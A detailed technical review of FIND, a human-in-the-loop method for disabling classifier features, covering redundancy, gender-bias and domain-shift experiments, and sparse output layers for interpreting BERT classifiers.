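Disabling rank C on Amazon lowered the score by only 0.008 when ranks A and B were still in use. Once rank A was disabled, disabling rank C as well lowered the score by another 0.075, from 0.744 to 0.669. All four product categories followed this pattern. For clothing, disabling rank C lowered F1 by 0.020 with rank A in place and by 0.146 without it. For office products, disabling rank C raised F1 by 0.006 with rank A in place and lowered it by 0.070 without rank A.

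Rank B had the same relationship with rank A, but the effects were larger. Disabling rank B lowered performance by 0.044 on its own and by 0.188 when rank A was already disabled. For every pair of ranks on both tasks, disabling both lowered performance by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each alone. The excess was smaller on Yelp, where disabling rank C made almost no difference even when rank A was already disabled.

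One possible cause is redundancy, where several features carry the same information. Suppose a rank A feature detects "album" and a rank C feature detects "songs", and the classifier needs at least one of them to recognise a music review. Out of 100 such reviews, 78 contain both words, 20 contain only "album" and 2 contain only "songs". Disabling only the "songs" feature makes the classifier miss 2 reviews. Disabling only the "album" feature makes it miss 20, and disabling "songs" as well makes it miss the other 80.

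Features that detect unrelated patterns can produce the same effect, because a classifier needs only enough evidence for the right class to outscore the others. Suppose three different features each add 1 to the correct class's score, while the wrong class has a score of 1.5. The classifier is still right after losing one feature, by 2 to 1.5, but wrong after losing two. The Amazon results show that poor-looking features can help when better ones are disabled, but not whether they duplicated the better ones.

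In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found the same pattern in larger experiments on image classifiers. Disabling many neurons together often did more harm than the sum of the separate effects, and they linked this to redundancy. They averaged their results over 35 or 50 networks for each setting, so the results depend less on chance differences between training runs than FIND's do.

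The amount of redundancy can also depend on the training method. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. According to *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on single neurons in language networks, one study found neurons specialised in word frequency in a model trained without dropout. A version trained with dropout spread the same information more redundantly.

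How much disabling a feature hurts the classifier depends on which others are already disabled. Someone using FIND who tested the Amazon features rank by rank would conclude that rank C hardly mattered. If they disabled rank C and later had to disable rank A features because of a shortcut, the classifier would need the rank C features.

Retraining the output layer doesn't necessarily prevent such losses. It can recover some performance by giving the remaining features new weights, and the scores in the table probably include this recovery. But it can't restore information that none of those features provide.

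### What the ranking leaves open about human judgement

The experiment doesn't compare the workers with a program. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by three statistics: how much a neuron's output varies, how much information it carries about the class, and how strongly it singles out one class. Within a single layer of networks that use ReLU, the last two statistics were related to how much the classifier depended on the neurons. FIND's CNN features also come from a single layer with ReLU, so a statistical ranking might have predicted the losses too, without paid workers.

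People have a clearer advantage over a statistical ranking in spotting shortcuts, which the ranking would favour. But this experiment couldn't show that advantage, because the training and test reviews came from the same sources. If a shortcut predicted sentiment in both sets, disabling it would lower the score even if a worker had correctly judged it irrelevant.

The results also reflect the combined judgement of ten people, with no separate score for a typical individual. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later recommended collective feedback because individual feedback can be incomplete or incorrect. They cited research in which people focused on the few features that differed most from their expectations and ignored the rest.

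The small training sets also limit the conclusions. With 100 Amazon reviews, a word cloud can contain at most 100 n-grams, and a larger training set might produce richer clouds and better filters. The three classifiers for each task differed in their random seeds, so comparing them doesn't show how much the results would change with a different sample of 100 reviews, or how much redundancy to expect in a classifier trained on thousands of texts.

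### The BiLSTM results

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the experiment with BiLSTMs, using two word clouds per feature. Unlike the CNN results, the BiLSTM results did not follow the workers' ranking closely.

| Disabled ranks | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| A | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| B | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| C | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| A and B | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| A and C | 0.787 | 0.754 |
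| B and C | 0.769 | 0.752 |

On Yelp, disabling the rank A features, which workers liked best, lowered the score by only 0.001, compared with 0.014 for rank B and 0.006 for rank C. On Amazon, when the researchers disabled one rank at a time, the losses followed the expected order, with A the largest and C the smallest. But when they kept only one rank, B did about as well as A (0.754 and 0.752).

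The researchers' explanation that the word clouds misdescribed the features fits the Yelp scores when only one rank of features was left on. The classifiers scored 0.787 with rank B alone and 0.769 with rank A alone, so rank B seems to have been more useful on its own as well as in combination with the others.

Disabling two-thirds of the Yelp classifiers' features lowered macro F1 by at most 0.036, which the researchers took as a sign of considerable redundancy. If ranks B and C carried most of the same information as rank A, disabling rank A would lower the score only slightly, even if the workers had judged every feature correctly. Redundancy could also explain why rank A did worse alone, if its ten features mostly duplicated one another while those in rank B detected a wider range of patterns.

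Disabling a feature also removes less from a BiLSTM than from a CNN. The units in each direction of a BiLSTM receive one another's outputs as they process the text, and FIND's mask cuts only the connection between a unit and the output layer. Information from a disabled unit can therefore still reach the output layer through other units. CNN filters work separately, so information from a disabled filter cannot reach the output layer through other filters.

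Inaccurate word clouds and redundancy could both have contributed, but the scores don't show how much each did. On Yelp, the scores after disabling rank A and after disabling rank B differed by only 0.013, with standard deviations of up to 0.01 over three runs, so even the order of those two ranks is uncertain.

Measuring redundancy directly could show whether the classifiers did well without rank A because other features carried the same information. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) groups neurons that duplicate one another and keeps one random neuron from each group. In BERT, a much larger language network, this removed 85% of the neurons without any loss in average accuracy. If the same procedure, applied to the 30 BiLSTM features, found no duplicates of the rank A features, inaccurate word clouds would become the more likely explanation.

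## FIND on biased and artefact-laden data: gains, costs and a vote that increased bias

In FIND's first experiment, the training and test reviews came from the same sources, so a shortcut that worked in training would also have worked in the test. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran two further experiments that could reveal the harm shortcuts do. In one, they trained classifiers on data with a gender bias and compared the errors on texts about men and women. In the other, they trained classifiers on texts from one source and tested them on texts from another.

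Following the crowd workers' votes reduced the gender bias of classifiers that sorted biographies, and it made classifiers of newsgroup messages more accurate on web pages. But it increased the gender bias of classifiers that detected abusive tweets.

### Biographies of surgeons and nurses

Bias in Bios is a dataset of short online biographies labelled with each person's occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and the FIND researchers used that team's code to build a version from web pages archived in August 2018. They kept only surgeons and nurses, leaving 3,832 biographies for training, 1,277 for development and 1,278 for testing. Their scores are not comparable with those of SHIFT, a 2024 method evaluated on a different split of the dataset.

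Most surgeons in the collection are men and most nurses are women, so a classifier can use words like "he" and "she" to guess the occupation. It often misclassifies female surgeons and male nurses as a result. Because these groups are small, the overall score can still be high.

### Measuring the gap between men and women

The researchers used two measures of bias that Dixon and colleagues defined in 2018, both calculated from a classifier's error rates. With "nurse" as the positive class, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of surgeons' biographies that the classifier labels "nurse". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of nurses' biographies that it labels "surgeon".

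The false positive equality difference (FPED) compares the overall FPR with the rate for each gender and adds up the two gaps:

FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

The false negative equality difference (FNED) is calculated the same way from the FNR. Lower values indicate less bias, and both measures are zero if each gender's rate equals the overall rate.

Suppose a test set contains 80 male and 20 female surgeons, and the classifier labels 2 of the men and 5 of the women as nurses. The false positive rates are 0.025 for men, 0.25 for women and 0.07 overall, so FPED is 0.045 + 0.18 = 0.225. This equals the difference between the men's and women's rates, as it always does when every text belongs to exactly one gender, because the overall rate then lies between those two rates.

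In these experiments, the researchers sorted texts into male and female groups by keywords, using 19 male terms such as "he" and "husband" and 18 female terms such as "she" and "wife". A text could belong to both groups, such as a male surgeon's biography that mentions "his wife", or to neither, such as a tweet about the weather.

If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of all harmless tweets as abusive, but 20% of those that mention men and 20% of those that mention women, FPED is 0.20 even though the classifier treats men and women alike. The gap between the genders' false positive rates can be smaller than FPED but never larger. FPED also doesn't show which gender has the higher rate.

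A useless classifier can score perfectly on both measures. If it labels every biography "surgeon", its FPR is 0 and its FNR is 1 for both men and women, so FPED and FNED are both zero. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) warns about such trivial predictions. Because they are possible, the two measures need to be read alongside an ordinary performance score.

### Less bias in the biographies

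The researchers firmly instructed the workers not to treat gender terms as a sign of either class. Following the workers' majority votes, the researchers disabled an average of 11.33 of the 30 features per classifier across the three classifiers.

They then looked at the word clouds themselves and found that some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". These mixed features respond to both the occupation and the shortcut. Most workers had judged them relevant to the occupation, so FIND had kept them.

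The researchers therefore asked one annotator to go through all the clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent n-grams contained a gender term, even if they also described the occupation. This stricter rule removed 12 features on average. The paper reports this as 33% of the features, but 12 out of 30 is 40%.

| Version | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
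| Crowd vote | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| One annotator, stricter rule | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |

The crowd vote cut FPED by about a third and FNED by more than half. The stricter rule cut FPED by about half and FNED by about three-quarters. These changes are several times larger than the variation between the three classifiers (standard deviations of at most 0.03). The stricter rule also gave lower values than both other versions by a statistically significant margin.

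The crowd and the annotator disabled almost the same number of features, so the further improvement must have come from the choice of features. The annotator's choice lowered macro F1 barely more than the crowd's did.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the fall in macro F1 slight, but the increase in errors is more noticeable. Under the stricter rule, accuracy fell from 0.951 to 0.934, so the classifier made about 84 mistakes on the 1,278 test biographies instead of about 63. Some loss was likely, because gender does predict occupation in this test set, and some female nurses' biographies may have contained little else that identified their occupation.

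The stricter rule also left some bias. First names could account for part of it, since a filter might respond to "Susan" without any of the listed gender terms. The embeddings are another possible source. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports that pre-trained embeddings gave higher FPED and FNED on average in toxic speech classifiers, which it attributes to gender bias in the embeddings. FIND's classifiers used fixed pre-trained embeddings, so a filter that responds to "nursing" might also respond weakly to "she", and disabling other features would not change that.

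### More bias on abusive tweets

The second gender test used tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither and published in 2016. The FIND researchers combined the first two labels into one class, "abusive", and trained classifiers on 10,144 tweets to separate it from "non-abusive". A false positive here is a non-abusive tweet that the classifier labels as abusive.

Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on this collection were strongly biased against women and tended to label texts about them as abusive even when the texts were harmless. More generally, according to *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023), a classifier tends to treat a concept as a cause of a label, and can rely on it too much, if the concept is over-represented among texts with that label.

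Workers judged the clouds as before, choosing among "abusive", "non-abusive" and "it could be either". Based on their votes, the researchers disabled 12 features on average.

| Version | Macro F1 | F1, abusive class | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.783 | 0.682 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Crowd vote | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| One annotator, stricter rule | 0.743 | 0.614 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

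The crowd vote raised FPED by 0.071, more than twice the standard deviation of either version. FNED rose by 0.008, well within the variation between classifiers. Performance also fell slightly, so following the vote would have given users a less accurate and more biased classifier.

The researchers tested the same classifiers on Wikitoxic, a set of 18,965 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used only comments that every annotator had labelled the same way. The crowd vote increased gender bias on this data too.

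The original classifiers transferred poorly to these comments. Their F1 was 0.973 for the non-abusive class but only 0.179 for the abusive one. These scores imply that a typical classifier correctly flagged only about 110 abusive comments and made about 990 errors. Even if every error had been a false alarm, the false positive rate would have been only about 5%. The original classifiers had the lowest FPED of the three versions, 0.052, but this is weak evidence of fairness because a classifier that so rarely labels a comment abusive can easily get a low FPED.

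### How mixed features survive a majority vote

After the vote, many of the remaining features in the tweet classifiers still responded to phrases that were both abusive and about a gender, such as "these girls are terrible". A worker who sees a cloud of such phrases will reasonably answer "abusive", because "terrible" is an insult. If the classifier also uses the feature as evidence of abuse, FIND keeps it.

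Telling workers to disregard gender terms does not prevent this. A worker who follows the instruction ignores "girls", sees "terrible" and still answers "abusive". Workers choose which class the word cloud suits and have no way to report that it also contains a shortcut. More voters wouldn't help either, because the feature would remain even if all ten answered correctly.

The vote can identify features that detect only gender. If a word cloud contains "she is", "she has" and "and she", most workers will probably answer "it could be either", and FIND will disable the feature. The vote therefore tends to remove these features and leave those that mix gender with other information, which can have serious consequences when the output layer is retrained.

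### Possible reasons for the increase

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the increase unexpected. They point to the surviving mixed features but don't explain why the bias rose above its original level. The explanations that follow are inferences from how FIND works.

Retraining may have given the mixed features more weight. Suppose a filter scores "these girls are terrible" by adding 1.5 for "girls" and 2 for "terrible". It then gives the harmless phrase "these girls are lovely" a score of 1.5. If this feature has weights of 0.3 for abusive and −0.3 for non-abusive, it moves the difference between the two class scores by 0.9 towards abusive. If the rest of the tweet moves the difference by 1.2 the other way, the probability of abuse is 0.43, and the classifier correctly calls the tweet harmless.

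If the workers' votes remove other features that helped to detect abuse, retraining may raise the weights of this filter to 0.5 and −0.5 to compensate. The filter then moves the difference for the same tweet by 1.5 towards abusive, which raises the probability to 0.57, and the classifier flags the tweet. The filter has no effect on "these men are lovely", which keeps a probability of 0.23. The classifier would wrongly flag more tweets about women but no more tweets about men, which would raise FPED.

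The workers may also have removed too much evidence that tweets were harmless. Surgeons and nurses each have their own vocabulary, so a word cloud can clearly suit either class, but harmless tweets can be about anything. If the classifier used a cloud of ordinary words as evidence for "non-abusive", a worker could easily answer "it could be either", and FIND would disable that feature. Tweets about women would then have less evidence to offset the word "girls", which the classifiercounted towards "abusive". This would explain why the same procedure worked on the biographies and failed on the tweets.

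Both explanations fit a rise in FPED with little change in FNED, but the published results cannot confirm either. One could test them by comparing the weights of the mixed features before and after retraining, measuring FPED after disabling the features but before retraining, or counting how many of the disabled features had supported the non-abusive class.

The method of measuring bias adds some uncertainty. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, argue that the original test set cannot reveal gender bias because it has the same biased distribution as the training set. They generated 1,152 sentences in pairs that differed only in a gender term, such as "man" and "woman", so if a classifier treats the two sentences in a pair differently, the gender term must be the reason.

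FIND used the same formulas but applied them to real texts selected by keyword. Tweets that mention women may also differ from those that mention men in topic and tone, which could explain some of the gap. Since FPED also compares gendered tweets with all tweets, part of the rise could reflect more false alarms in tweets about either gender. However, real texts show how a classifier behaves on the language people actually use, which a few sentence templates can't cover.

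### The cost of the stricter rule

The researchers also applied the stricter rule, which they called a "brutal" policy, to the tweet classifiers. One annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, including those that also detected abuse. This disabled 18 of the 30 features on average.

Under the stricter rule, FPED fell to 0.205 and FNED to 0.184, both below their original values. However, FPED was only 0.027 below the original, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both versions, and the new values were not significantly better than those of both other versions. The stricter rule clearly avoided the increase in bias that followed the crowd vote, but there is little evidence that it made the tweet classifiers fairer than the originals.

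The loss of performance is easier to see. Macro F1 fell by 0.040, and F1 for the abusive class, which matters most for detecting abuse, fell by 0.068. Accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.791, or about 100 more errors on the 3,382 test tweets. On Wikitoxic, macro F1 fell by about 1%. The stricter rule reduced FNED there and barely changed FPED.

The tweets are a hard case for a rule that removes every feature with a gender word, because sexism is one of the two kinds of abuse in the data. Sexist tweets are often about women, so a word like "girls" is part of what makes some of them sexist. The rule will also remove evidence that a human moderator would want to use. In the biographies, by contrast, "she" is not evidence of the person's qualifications as a surgeon.

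Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that Park's team also found it hard to reduce bias while maintaining performance. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* tested similar methods on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and on other collections. The best compromise combined corrected embeddings, training texts with the genders swapped, and prior training on another collection, but no single combination was best on every dataset. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also found that existing methods had limited success in preventing biased behaviour, in this case with swear words, mentions of identity and African American English. FIND's difficulty with the tweets is therefore at least partly due to the task itself.

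### Personal names in newsgroup messages

The third experiment tested whether FIND could help a classifier handle texts from a new source. For the first task, the researchers trained classifiers on 863 messages from 20 Newsgroups to separate those about atheism from those about Christianity. They tested the classifiers on 717 other messages from the same newsgroups and on Religion, a set of 1,819 web pages about the same two topics. Ribeiro and colleagues had collected these pages for their work on LIME.

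Workers chose between "atheism", "Christian" and "it could be either". Based on their votes, the researchers disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features. The table shows the macro F1 before and after disabling, and results from a second task on product reviews.

| Training texts | Test texts | Original | Crowd vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 Newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 | −0.025 |
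| 20 Newsgroups | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 | +0.068 |
| Amazon clothing | Amazon clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 | −0.006 |
| Amazon clothing | Amazon music | 0.695 | 0.701 | +0.006 |
| Amazon clothing | Amazon, mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 | +0.004 |

The newsgroup classifiers lost some accuracy on messages from the same source but gained more than twice as much on the web pages. Most of the gain came from the atheism class, whose F1 rose by about 0.15 from 0.567.

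Many prominent words in the word clouds for atheism were personal names, such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". The researchers had removed the messages' headers and footers, but names can appear in the body too, for example when a reply quotes an earlier message. The same names occur in the training and test messages, so they help to identify the atheism group in both, but they don't help with web pages written by other people.

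A feature that stays at zero on a web page has no effect on its classification, whether or not someone has disabled it. So if the name features stayed at zero on all the web pages, all of the improvement must have come from retraining. While the names were available, the classifier learned little from other evidence. Suppose a training message contains both "Keith" and "atheists", and the name alone raises the probability of atheism to 0.95. The gradient for the weight of the "atheists" feature is proportional to the remaining error, which is only 0.05. If the probability is 0.6 without the name, the error is 0.4 and the gradient is eight times as large. Retraining strengthens the remaining features in both experiments, but here these include good ones that detect terms such as "atheists" and "science".

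The name features may also have done direct harm. Embeddings give similar words similar numbers, so a filter that detects "Keith" might also respond to other first names. A mention of Peter or Paul could then make the classifier more likely to label a page about Christianity as atheism. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from each cause.

The names predicted the topic of the newsgroup messages, and a classifier that uses them will score better as long as the same people keep posting, so the loss on those messages doesn't mean that the workers made mistakes. The original classifier would be better for sorting new messages from the same group and period, but the edited one would be better for recognising texts about atheism elsewhere.

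### Small gains on product reviews

For the second task, the researchers trained classifiers to label reviews as positive or negative, using 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They then tested the classifiers on music reviews, on a mixture of Amazon reviews and on Yelp restaurant reviews. The training reviews had no obvious shortcuts, but the researchers still disabled 6 features based on the workers' votes.

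One disabled feature responded strongly to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". The phrase often appeared in positive clothing reviews, but a child's age is no reason for a review to be positive. The phrase is also less likely to help classify reviews of music or restaurants.

Macro F1 rose by only 0.006 on music and 0.004 on the mixed products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also report an improvement on the Yelp reviews, where the original classifiers scored 0.789. On music, the improvement came entirely from negative reviews, whose F1 rose from 0.640 to 0.668, while the F1 for positive reviews stayed at 0.722. The average of the two class scores therefore rose by 0.014, more than the published 0.006, probably because the researchers used the alternative formula for macro F1.

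The gains on music and mixed products were statistically significant under an approximate randomisation test, which repeatedly swaps two classifiers' predictions on randomly chosen texts and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears. With 8,302 music reviews and 100,000 mixed reviews, the test can detect small differences. But it accounts only for chance in the choice of test texts, and the gain on music was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.01.

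### Missing comparisons

The results for these experiments cover the original classifiers and the ones that people edited, but not classifiers with the same number of features disabled at random. That comparison matters because random choices would also remove some of the shortcuts. Disabling 11.33 of 30 features at random would remove about 38% of the gender features on average, while the crowd vote on the biographies reduced FPED by 35%.

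Random choices might still have reduced the bias less. They would have left more of the plain gender features in place for retraining to strengthen, and the 56% fall in FNED is harder to attribute to luck. They would probably also have reduced accuracy more, because workers in the first experiment could tell useful features from poor ones. But without a comparison with random choices, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the workers' judgement. The same applies to the newsgroup classifiers, which lost almost half of their features.

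The researchers also did not include a version in which they retrained the output layer without disabling any features. The edited classifiers therefore received extra training that the originals did not. This would make no difference if the original weights had already converged, but developers often stop training earlier to avoid fitting the training texts too closely. In that case, the extra training alone could have raised or lowered the scores.

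The stricter rule has a different weakness. The researchers wrote it after seeing the crowd's results and the surviving features, then tested it on the same biographies. The rule is simple and its effect was large, so the effect was probably not just chance. Fixing the rule in advance and applying it to a new biased dataset would have been a stronger test.

The rule also depends on knowing what the bias is. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that FIND could remove religious, racial and gender bias together, even if users did not know about them beforehand. But in both gender tests, the workers' instructions already mentioned gender, and the annotator was looking for gender words. A program could do much of the annotator's job by searching each feature's top n-grams for the keywords the researchers used to calculate FPED. People were still useful for noticing that mixed features existed,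 which led to the rule.

The newsgroup task is closer to discovering an unknown shortcut. The researchers knew that the messages contained many irrelevant clues, but the workers only had to decide whether a word cloud suited atheism or Christianity. They could reject a cloud of names even if nobody had listed those names in advance.

### Obvious and subtle faults

In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni judge that FIND works better on significant faults than on less obvious ones. They suggest that an overview of a complex model can rarely show enough detail for users to notice and correct every fault. Their example of a less obvious fault is the change from one product type to another in the review task, where the gains were small.

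Their example of a significant fault is gender bias in abusive language detection, which is an odd choice because the crowd vote made that bias worse and the stricter rule reduced it only slightly. The biographies and the newsgroup messages support their judgement better, because in both cases the shortcut consisted of words that a reader could recognise at once, and disabling features clearly helped. The results on the tweets suggest that a shortcut can be easy to see but hard to remove if the same features also detect what the classifier is supposed to find.

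The original paper attributes the small gains on product reviews to the quality of the classifiers, most of whose features were already relevant. Missing features may also have limited the gains. The classifiers scored 0.862 on clothing reviews but only 0.695 on music reviews, so they had plenty of room to improve. Some of that gap probably came from phrases that are common in music reviews but rare in clothing reviews, for which the classifiers had never learned filters. Disabling features can't add those filters, however well people judge the word clouds.

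## Transformers: from thirty features to hundreds

The CNNs in the FIND experiments had 30 hidden features each, while BERT-base, a widely used language network, has 768. BERT is a transformer, a type of network that processes all the words of a text together and updates a vector for each word in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads control how much information flows from one word's vector to another's. Developers usually take a BERT already trained on large amounts of general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of their own task. The hidden features usually come from the final vector of a marker placed before the first word.

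Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list the number of features as a limitation of FIND. With ten workers per word cloud, the 768 features of a BERT-base classifier would need 7,680 answers, compared with 300 for thirty features. They suggest disabling attention heads instead of individual features, which would leave 144 components to inspect.

They did not test this, and FIND would need changes first. An attention head has no weight in the output layer, so it would have no supported class to compare with the workers' answers. Disabling a head would also change the extractor, including the features that people had already judged.

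### A sparse output layer

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) left the extractor unchanged and fitted a new output layer in which most weights are exactly zero. A person then has to inspect only the few features the layer still uses.

They fitted this layer with the elastic net, a standard statistical method. For a task with a numerical target, it finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

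(1/2N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·β + β₀ − yᵢ)² + λ [½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|]

Here xᵢ is the feature vector of text i, yᵢ is its target and N is the number of texts. The researchers first rescale the features to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that their weights are comparable. The first part measures the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the squares of the weights and their absolute values. For classification, an error measure suited to class probabilities replaces the squared error.

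The part of the penalty based on absolute sizes produces the zeros. At each training step, it moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero, and any weight already within that distance becomes exactly zero. If the distance is 0.02, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.28 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0. A feature keeps its weight only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset this pull. The squared part shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so it would never bring a weight all the way to zero.

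Wong and colleagues fitted layers for a range of λ values, from a penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero to a very weak one. They then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

A zero weight in the sparse layer has the same effect as FIND's mask, but here an algorithm selects the features by how well they predict the training labels, so it can keep shortcuts. The sparse layer makes human inspection feasible, but inspection is still needed.

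### What the five largest weights reveal

The researchers tested BERT classifiers on film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on Wikipedia comments. They balanced the comment test sets, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For each classifier, they measured accuracy with all features, with only the five that had the largest weights, and without those five.

| Task | Output layer | All features | Top five only | Without top five |
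|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentiment | Standard | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| SST sentiment | Sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Toxic comments | Standard | 83.33% | 55.35% | 57.87% |
| Toxic comments | Sparse | 82.47% | 82.33% | 50.00% |
| Obscene comments | Standard | 80.41% | 50.03% | 50.00% |
| Obscene comments | Sparse | 77.32% | 72.39% | 50.00% |
| Insults | Standard | 72.72% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
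| Insults | Sparse | 77.14% | 75.80% | 50.00% |

Inspecting the five most heavily weighted features of the standard SST classifier would reveal very little about how it decides. Those five alone give an accuracy of 53.10%, and disabling them lowers the classifier's accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points. In the sparse version, five features account for all of the accuracy, so a person who understands them understands nearly everything the output layer uses.

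A classifier that gives every comment the same label scores exactly 50% on a balanced test set. This can happen when the output layer's constant no longer suits the remaining features, even if they still contain useful information, so the scores of exactly 50% need some caution. The figures measure how much the fitted layer depends on its top five features, which may differ from how well a newly fitted layer could do without them.

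### Word clouds for BERT

A BERT feature, like a BiLSTM feature, has no single n-gram to display. Wong and colleagues used LIME to explain the value of a hidden feature instead of the classifier's prediction. LIME removes different words from a sentence, records how that value changes and fits a simple linear model to estimate each word's contribution.

The researchers ran LIME on every sentence in the validation set, which consists of held-out texts from the same source as the training data. For each word, they averaged the contributions over all the sentences that contained it. If "dull" contributed −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 in three sentences, its average would be −0.4. They put the 30 words with the strongest averages into the cloud, drawing separate clouds for words that raise a feature and words that lower it.

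These clouds leave out more than FIND's clouds for CNNs. Like the BiLSTM clouds, they show single words without context. The averages also don't reflect how often a word occurs, so a word that appears in only one sentence can look more important than one with a steady effect across hundreds of sentences.

In the sparse SST classifier, the three features with the largest weights for positive sentiment responded to positive words. In the standard classifier, the feature with the second-largest weight for positive sentiment responded to negative words. A worker using FIND would probably reject that feature, although the table suggests that rejecting it would make little difference.

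Wong and colleagues tested the clouds by using them to change predictions. They took a word that supported the predicted sentiment through some feature and replaced it with a word from that feature's opposite cloud. For example, changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the positive score from 0.73 to 0.34. These substitutions reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the standard one. This is reasonable evidence that the clouds identify words that matter to the sparse classifier, though replacing praise with criticism would often change a sentiment classifier's prediction anyway.

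They also tested whether people could use the features to predict a classifier's behaviour, but only with images. Participants saw computer-generated pictures of the patterns that five features detect, then chose which of three photographs the classifier would match most strongly to an unnamed class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing. The study supports sparse layers in general but doesn't show that people can interpret word clouds for BERT.

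### Identity words in toxic comment classifiers

The most useful findings came from two published classifiers of toxic comments. Earlier research had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. The second, Debiased-BERT, was trained to reduce this bias.

In Toxic-BERT with a sparse output layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. With the standard layer, they made up only 7.5% of the words for the ten most heavily weighted features. An inspector who looked only at those ten features could easily have missed the bias. Researchers had previously measured it by collecting labels for the identity groups mentioned in comments, but the word clouds didn't require them.

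Identity words were no longer prominent in Debiased-BERT's clouds for toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that detect non-toxicity. The training seemed to have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

To test this, Wong and colleagues added an identity word to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly. Adding "christianity" changed the label to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The standard version also labelled 62.2% of these edited comments non-toxic, so the new output layer was not the only cause.

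The test has some weaknesses. The published examples started with toxicity scores of only 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and adding the word lowered them by 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers also report no comparison with a neutral word, such as "gardening", which might have lowered some scores too. And because they selected comments that the sparse version had classified correctly, the standard version may have classified some of them as non-toxic even before the word was added. Even so, the researchers used the word clouds to make a specific prediction about an unexpected fault, and the test supported it.

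The sparse layer reduced accuracy more in this classifier, from 91.61% to 87.59% for toxic comments and from 77.49% to 68.96% for threats. For threats, the sparse layer's top five features alone gave only 50% accuracy, so five word clouds would not have been enough to understand how the classifier identified threats.

### Diagnosis without disabling

Wong and colleagues used the clouds to find faults in the text classifiers, and they ran the tests with only the top features as measurements, not repairs. They did not ask anyone to disable features, so their results don't show whether disabling the features that detect identity words would have made Debiased-BERT fairer, or how much it would have reduced accuracy.

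They did set individual features to zero in an image classifier. For each misclassified photograph, a formula found the feature that most strongly favoured the wrong class over the correct one. Setting that feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the mistakes. But the formula requires the correct answer, and each change applied to one photograph, so this was a way to explain errors after the fact. People then judged whether the pattern the feature detects was visible in the photograph. They said yes about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for randomly chosen features.

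Applying FIND to a sparse BERT classifier would also make retraining riskier. In the CNNs, people had inspected every feature that retraining could strengthen. If someone disabled one of the five SST features and refitted the sparse layer, the elastic net could replace it with one of the hundreds of features nobody had inspected. They would then have to inspect any new features, and perhaps repeat the process several times.

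### A feature that seems to change its meaning

All of this assumes that a word cloud shows what a feature detects in general. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a BERT feature can depend on which texts people use to examine it.

They computed BERT's 768 final features for 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For selected features, they looked at the ten sentences from one source that gave the highest values. On the Quora questions, feature 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets, coats or bags.

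Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a feature's top sentences or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual features, compared with 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they didn't carry over from one source to another. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per feature across the four sources.

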